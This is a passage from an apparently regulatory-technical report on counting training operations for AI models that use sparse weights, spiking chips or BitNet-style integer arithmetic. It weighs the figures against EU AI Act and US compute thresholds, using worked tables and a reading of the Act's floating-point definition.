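Cerebras researchers applied the idea to language models in *SPDF* (sparse pre-training and dense fine-tuning). They pre-trained a GPT-style model of 1.3 billion parameters with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, then trained all the weights during fine-tuning for particular tasks. Pre-training took 2.5 times fewer operations than for a dense model, with no significant loss of accuracy on the tasks. The reduction would have been fourfold if the sparsity had applied to every operation, which implies that roughly a fifth of the dense model's operations were in parts that stayed dense.

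*Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* describes pruning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, then continuing pre-training with the pruned weights held at zero. With up to 70% of the weights at zero, the models matched the dense original after fine-tuning. The sparsity benefits whoever runs the model, but it saves no training compute overall because Meta had already pre-trained the original with all its weights. The EU's cumulative count includes those operations in the sparse model's total.

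The largest of these experiments trained a 13-billion-parameter model on chips from SambaNova, which also start computations as data arrives. *Training Large Language Models Efficiently with Sparsity and Dataflow* (2023) reports the same quality as a dense model and a 4.5-fold speed-up. But the speed-up is relative to a dense run on Nvidia's A100, so it reflects both sparsity and the change of chip.

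For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI trained much sparser language models on ordinary GPUs to make the models' inner workings easier to understand. After each training step, the software kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. According to the paper, GPUs handle these matrices badly because they load them in regular tiles, and scattered non-zero weights would make them use most of their memory bandwidth to move zeros.

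The GPUs skipped some of the multiplications by zero, because the team had special code for sparse multiplication in parts of the model. The team also tried the 2:4 pattern, which helped somewhat with the less sparse models. According to the paper, using sparse code everywhere would take much more work. The number of operations the GPUs executed was therefore between the dense and sparse counts, depending on which parts the team had optimised.

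### One model with two executed counts

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 200 billion weights on 16.7 trillion tokens, and 75% of the weights are zero throughout training, leaving 50 billion non-zero. The dense-equivalent count is 6 × 200 billion × 16.7 trillion, or 2.0 × 10^25 operations.

| Training set-up | Executed operations | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs that multiply the zeros | 2.0 × 10^25 | above |
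| Chips that skip zeros in two of the three matrix products | 1.0 × 10^25 | on the line |
| Chips that skip zeros, with a fifth of the work left dense | 8.0 × 10^24 | below |
| Chips that skip zeros in all three products | 5.0 × 10^24 | below |

The third product, which calculates the weight adjustments, stays dense in the second row. Some sparse-training methods need the full product at every step to decide where new weights should go. RigL needs it only about once every hundred steps, which adds about 1% to the last row. *SPDF* keeps its zeros fixed and so never needs the full product, but the developer still needs hardware and software that can leave out the adjustments for individual weights.

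All four runs could produce the same model, and counting only non-zero weights gives 5.0 × 10^24 operations for each. Erben and colleagues, who recommend that count, concede that compiler settings and chip instructions change the true number of operations, so any estimate is approximate. This matters more with sparse weights, because OpenAI's experience suggests that a software update in the middle of training could change the executed count severalfold.

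The non-zero count is the better legal measure when weights are zero, but the developer would need mask records from the whole run to show that three quarters of the operations were multiplications by zero. The run would take about 14 million H100-hours at 40% of the dense 16-bit peak. Without records covering all of it, the Commission could reasonably insist on the higher count, which includes those multiplications.

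The operation count also has to use the number of non-zero weights at each stage of training. If the developer trains all 200 billion weights in the final stage, as in *SPDF*, each token in that stage takes the full six operations per weight on any hardware. About 4.2 trillion tokens of dense training would bring the total from 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 operations.

Estimating operations from hardware is riskier for a wafer than for a GPU. If 100 WSE-3 systems train a model with 75% zero weights for 116 days, at 40% of their dense peak of 12.5 petaflop/s each, they execute 5.0 × 10^24 operations. Using the advertised peak of 125 petaflop/s with the same 40% gives 5.0 × 10^25, which is ten times the actual number and more than even the dense-equivalent count. Under the method in Erben and colleagues' main text, the developer would use the peak that matches the sparsity pattern, but Cerebras publishes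 no peak for 75% zeros. Calculating one from the dense peak gives 50 petaflop/s and a total of 2.0 × 10^25, which includes all the skipped operations.

### No known run near the thresholds

No developer is publicly known to have trained a leading model with sparse weights, and the experiments so far have been far smaller. Even if SambaNova's 13-billion-parameter model had been trained on two trillion tokens, its dense-equivalent count would be about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, a sixtieth of the EU's threshold. A secret run is possible, but developers have little reason to try one because a mixture of experts saves a similar amount of computation on the GPUs they already own.

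Cerebras now emphasizes running models more than training them. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, describe the new system as built for inference, where its main advantage is memory bandwidth. Cerebras's presentation from the same month, *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), sets targets for how fast its next system will generate text but none for training. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, all for inference, in a deal worth more than $10 billion.

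## Spiking and multiplication-free computing

Cerebras's hardware skips a multiplication when the weight is zero, while spiking chips, which imitate nerve cells, skip it when the input sends no signal. BitNet, a design for language models, uses weights with so few possible values that additions can replace almost all multiplications. Spiking chips and BitNet models can both run on integers. The EU threshold refers to floating-point operations, while American texts refer to "integer or floating-point" ones, so some computations count only under the American wording.

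### Spikes and synaptic operations

A spiking neuron is a small unit that keeps a running total, its membrane potential. Weighted connections, called synapses, link it to other neurons. In each time step of a common model, "leaky integrate-and-fire", the neuron does the following:

1. It lets part of its total leak away.
2. For each input that has just sent a signal (a spike), it adds the weight of that synapse.
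3. If the total reaches a threshold, it sends a spike of its own and subtracts the threshold.

Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give a formula for this:

v(t+1) = λ × v(t) − V × s(t) + x(t+1)

Here v is the total, λ is the share of it left after the leak, V is the threshold, and x is the sum of the weights whose inputs fired. The term s is 1 if the neuron has just fired and 0 otherwise.

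A synaptic operation is the processing of one spike at one synapse. Suppose a neuron has four inputs with weights 3, −1, 2 and 5, and only the first and third fire. The chip does two synaptic operations, adding the weights 3 and 2. The dense-equivalent count would be four MACs, or eight operations.

Whether a synaptic operation is a full MAC depends on the chip. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* describes two generations of research chips. On the first Loihi, a spike was either present or absent, so the chip only added the weight. On Loihi 2, a spike can carry an integer that multiplies the weight. If the two spikes in the example carry the values 2 and 4, the neuron calculates 3 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 14, which takes two MACs.

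The number of synaptic operations also depends on how software turns an activation into spikes. For an activation of 100, the simplest code that Pan and colleagues describe sends 100 spikes, so the chip adds each weight 100 times. Another code sends the number in binary, 1100100, which takes three spikes. An ordinary chip would do one MAC per weight. A spiking chip can therefore do more operations than the dense-equivalent count, even though it is idle most of the time.

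### Hala Point's 20 petaops

In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a research system with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel advertises a peak of 20 petaops (20 quadrillion operations per second) and an efficiency above 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt.

According to a footnote to the efficiency figure, Intel fed random noise to a network of 14,784 layers after pruning 90% of the weights. About 10% of the neurons were active, so the chips had to process only about 1% of the pairs of weights and activations in the dense network.

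Intel also states that Hala Point can process 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second. At two operations per synapse, that is 0.76 petaops, about a twenty-sixth of the advertised peak of 20 petaops. Most of that peak must therefore consist of operations that are counted but skipped. The table also shows the TPP, the US export metric, that each chip would have.

| Basis | Trillion operations per second | TPP per chip |
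|---|---|---|
| Hala Point, advertised peak | 20,000 | 139 |
| Hala Point, synapse rate | 760 | 5.3 |
| Hala Point, 1% of the advertised peak | 200 | 1.4 |
| One H100, dense 8-bit peak | 1,979 | 15,832 |

Measured by synapse rate, the 1,152 chips together do less than half the dense arithmetic of one H100. Even at its advertised peak, each chip is far below the lowest TPP threshold of 1,600.

The metric still fits spiking chips poorly. A chip that uses only binary spikes never multiplies, so a MAC-based formula, read literally, would give it a score of zero however fast it runs. An official could reply that adding a weight is the same as multiplying it by one and adding the result.

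Loihi 2 can also skip operations on non-zero numbers. In the test network, neurons sent a message only when their activation changed significantly. If an activation rises from 7 to 9 and the weight is 3, the chip adds 3 × 2 to a total that already contains 3 × 7. If the activation stays at 7, the chip skips the multiplication. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only non-zero weights for sparse models, but that count would still include the skipped multiplication.

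### Language models and spiking hardware

Nobody appears to have trained a large language model on a spiking chip. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted an already trained model with 370 million parameters for inference. They ran one block of the model on a single chip. Their speed and energy figures for the whole model are preliminary estimates. The table compares these estimates with figures for the same model on an H100, processing one 16,000-token text at a time.

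| Task | Loihi 2, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second | Loihi 2, millijoules per token | H100, millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 41.5 | 13.5 | 405 | 9,800 |
| Reading text | 6,632 | 84,600 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

Loihi 2 does much better when the model generates one token after another. When the model processes many tokens at once, the H100 is almost 13 times as fast and uses a quarter of the energy. The model also processes whole texts in parallel during training, so these results give little reason to expect spiking chips to be good at training.

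SpikingBrain is a family of language models with spiking neurons, but Pan and colleagues trained it on hundreds of conventional GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. During training, the software rounds each activation to a whole number of spikes in a single step. It spreads the spikes over time only for inference on spiking hardware, so spiking does not affect the training operation count.

The 7-billion-parameter version started from Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on about 150 billion more tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^21 operations. The larger version has 76 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active, and its training took about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. The EU's cumulative count also includes the original model's training on 18 trillion tokens, which adds about 7.6 × 10^23 operations. Both versions are still below a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold.

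The successor, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), took even less compute to train. Converting a 4-billion-parameter model took fewer than 7,000 A100 GPU-hours, which would be 7.9 × 10^21 operations at most if the chips had run at their dense 16-bit peak throughout. The reported savings on spiking hardware come from simulation and include 46.5% less power than ordinary 8-bit integer arithmetic at one clock speed.

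In that simulation, 64% of the positions in the spike sequences were empty. If each 8-bit activation takes eight time steps, the average activation still causes 2.9 additions per weight, more than the two operations in a MAC, so the savings would come from simpler operations rather than fewer. Pan and colleagues call conventional spiking neurons "poorly suited to large-scale training" because training on GPUs needs high parallelism and more precise information than a spike carries.

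### How BitNet replaces multiplications

*BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) keeps the usual structure of a language model but restricts the weights in most of its matrices to +1 and −1 and rounds the activations to 8-bit integers. Multiplying an activation by +1 or −1 only keeps or flips its sign, so activations of 6, 2, 3 and 1 with weights +1, −1, −1 and +1 give 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. The layer then rescales the result.

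To multiply an m by n matrix by an n by p matrix, BitNet uses as many additions as an ordinary model but only m × p + m × n multiplications, for scaling, instead of m × n × p. With 512 tokens and a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, multiplications fall from 8.6 billion to 4.2 million and additions stay at 8.6 billion, so the total number of operations falls by about half.

*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) presents a later version that also allows weights of zero, so a suitable chip could skip some additions as well. In the similar model that Abreu and colleagues adapted, about 35% of these coarse weights are zero.

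Training saves less than inference because it needs finer numbers. A small correction rarely flips a weight from −1 to +1, so the software keeps a high-precision "latent" copy of each weight in which corrections can accumulate. It takes the signs from this copy in each forward pass. The three matrix products of a training step then need the following operations per weight per token:

- **Forward pass:** one addition, because the weights are +1 or −1.
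- **Passing the error back:** one addition, for the same reason, but on high-precision numbers.
- **Correcting the weights:** one multiplication and one addition, because this product combines activations with errors and does not use the coarse weights.

That makes four operations instead of six on hardware designed to take advantage of it. A GPU's Tensor Cores would execute all six, because they multiply by +1 and −1 as they would by any other number.

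### Where the factor of 0.16 comes from

Erben and colleagues suggest a far larger reduction, writing that BitNet could lower the usual coefficient of six operations per parameter per token to as little as 0.16. At 0.16, a training run of 3.7 × 10^26 operations by the usual count would fall just below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The figure comes from energy use. For a model with 30 billion parameters and an input of 512 tokens, Wang and colleagues estimate that the matrix arithmetic takes 7.66 joules with 16-bit numbers and 0.20 joules with BitNet. The ratio is 38.3, and dividing 6 by 38.3 gives 0.16. (Erben and colleagues give the energies in picojoules, which does not affect the ratio.)

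Only a factor of about two in this ratio comes from doing fewer operations, and the remaining factor of 19 comes from using less energy per operation. In the energy model that Wang and colleagues use, a 16-bit floating-point addition on a 7-nanometre chip takes 0.16 picojoules, and an 8-bit integer addition takes 0.007.

An energy ratio also changes with things that have no effect on the number of operations in BitNet:

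| BitNet model | Compared with | Chip technology | Energy ratio | Resulting coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 16-bit | 7 nm | 38.3 | 0.16 |
| 30 billion parameters | 16-bit | 45 nm | 31.5 | 0.19 |
| 6.7 billion parameters | 16-bit | 7 nm | 28 | 0.21 |
| 30 billion parameters | 32-bit | 7 nm | 130 | 0.05 |

By the same method, switching an ordinary model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers would lower its coefficient from 6 to 1.8. The European Commission rules out this reduction, because its guidelines count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision".

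Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio for inference, not training, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The coefficient of six, however, includes the backward pass. If BitNet's training represents errors as 16-bit numbers, the three matrix products together would use a little less than half the energy of ordinary 16-bit training, even on ideal hardware.

In the same passage, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations actually performed. This is the better rule, and it gives a coefficient between four and six for the original BitNet.

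### Integers under the AI Act

The AI Act's definition covers only operations and assignments involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, it excludes integer-only arithmetic. California's SB 53 and the US texts with similar wording include such arithmetic.

| Computation | AI Act, read literally | "Integer or floating-point" |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit or 8-bit floating-point arithmetic | included | included |
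| 8-bit integer MACs on a GPU | excluded | included |
| Synaptic operations on Loihi 2 | excluded | included |
| BitNet's forward additions on integer hardware | excluded | included |
| BitNet's weight corrections in floating point | included | included |
| Copying a floating-point number | included | probably excluded |

Whether a calculation counts under the EU definition can depend on how the computer stores the numbers. In their GPU tests, Abreu and colleagues used "fake quantization", which rounds values as if they were integers but does the arithmetic in floating point. The EU definition would cover those operations but not the matching fixed-point operations on Loihi 2.

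For a BitNet model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the two definitions could give different answers at a threshold of 10^25:

| Hardware | All operations | Floating-point operations only |
|---|---|---|
| GPU that does every product in floating point | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Integer additions in the forward pass, the rest in floating point | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
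| Additions in the forward pass and the error calculation | 1.2 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |

The last row falls below the EU threshold only if the forward additions do not count. A model trained entirely with integer arithmetic would have a count close to zero under the literal EU definition, even if its training exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

A developer could support the literal reading by citing Wang and colleagues, who write that counting FLOPs does not apply to models whose computation is mostly integer operations. The Act's wording also supports this reading, because the legislature defined floating-point operations and did not mention integers.

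The Act's threshold applies to the amount of computation "measured in floating point operations", which could mean that the floating-point operation is a unit for all computation, including integer operations, just as horsepower is a unit for the power of any engine. The Commission's guidelines also refer to "all operations". But the next words concern floating-point precision, so the Commission may not have had integers in mind, and guidelines cannot change the Act's definition. Including integers fits the threshold's purpose better, since using a different number format does not make a model less capable.

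### Prospects at threshold scale

Spiking hardware is very unlikely to train a model near the thresholds soon. To do 10^25 operations in 100 days at the full synapse rate, a developer would need about 1,500 Hala Points, or 1.75 million Loihi 2 chips. About 2,900 H100s could do the same work at 40% of their dense 16-bit peak. Memory is another obstacle, because Loihi chips have no external memory and must store every weight on the chips. A trillion weights would fill eight Hala Points, and training would need more memory for errors and corrections.

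A spiking system would be much more competitive if a model could learn with only 1% of its weight-activation pairs in use, the share used in Intel's test. A dense-equivalent run of 10^25 operations, or 5 × 10^24 MACs, would then need about 5 × 10^22 synaptic operations. But Intel measured how fast a network ran when fed with noise and did not test whether it could learn. Intel's software for Loihi 2 supports training networks offline by the standard method and then moving them to the chip. Intel describes Hala Point as a research prototype.

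BitNet is closer to ordinary practice, but its known training runs are small. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* compares a BitNet model with a conventional 3-billion-parameter model at two trillion training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.6 × 10^22 operations. The main attraction is cheaper inference, so a developer could train a BitNet model on GPUs without reducing the executed operation count and still get most of the benefit. Developers also have little reason to train with integers on Nvidia's latest hardware, Rubin, because its 8-bit floating-point rate is 70 times its 8-bit integer rate.

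The integer question could arise sooner through synthetic data. The EU's cumulative count includes the operations used to generate unpublished training data, and developers can already run finished models with 8-bit integer weights and activations. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations on data that took 2 × 10^24 integer operations to generate, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. On the literal reading, only the floating-point operations count, so the model stays below the threshold. The Commission could state in its guidelines that each integer operation counts as one floating-point operation, but a developer could still challenge that reading in the Court of Justice.
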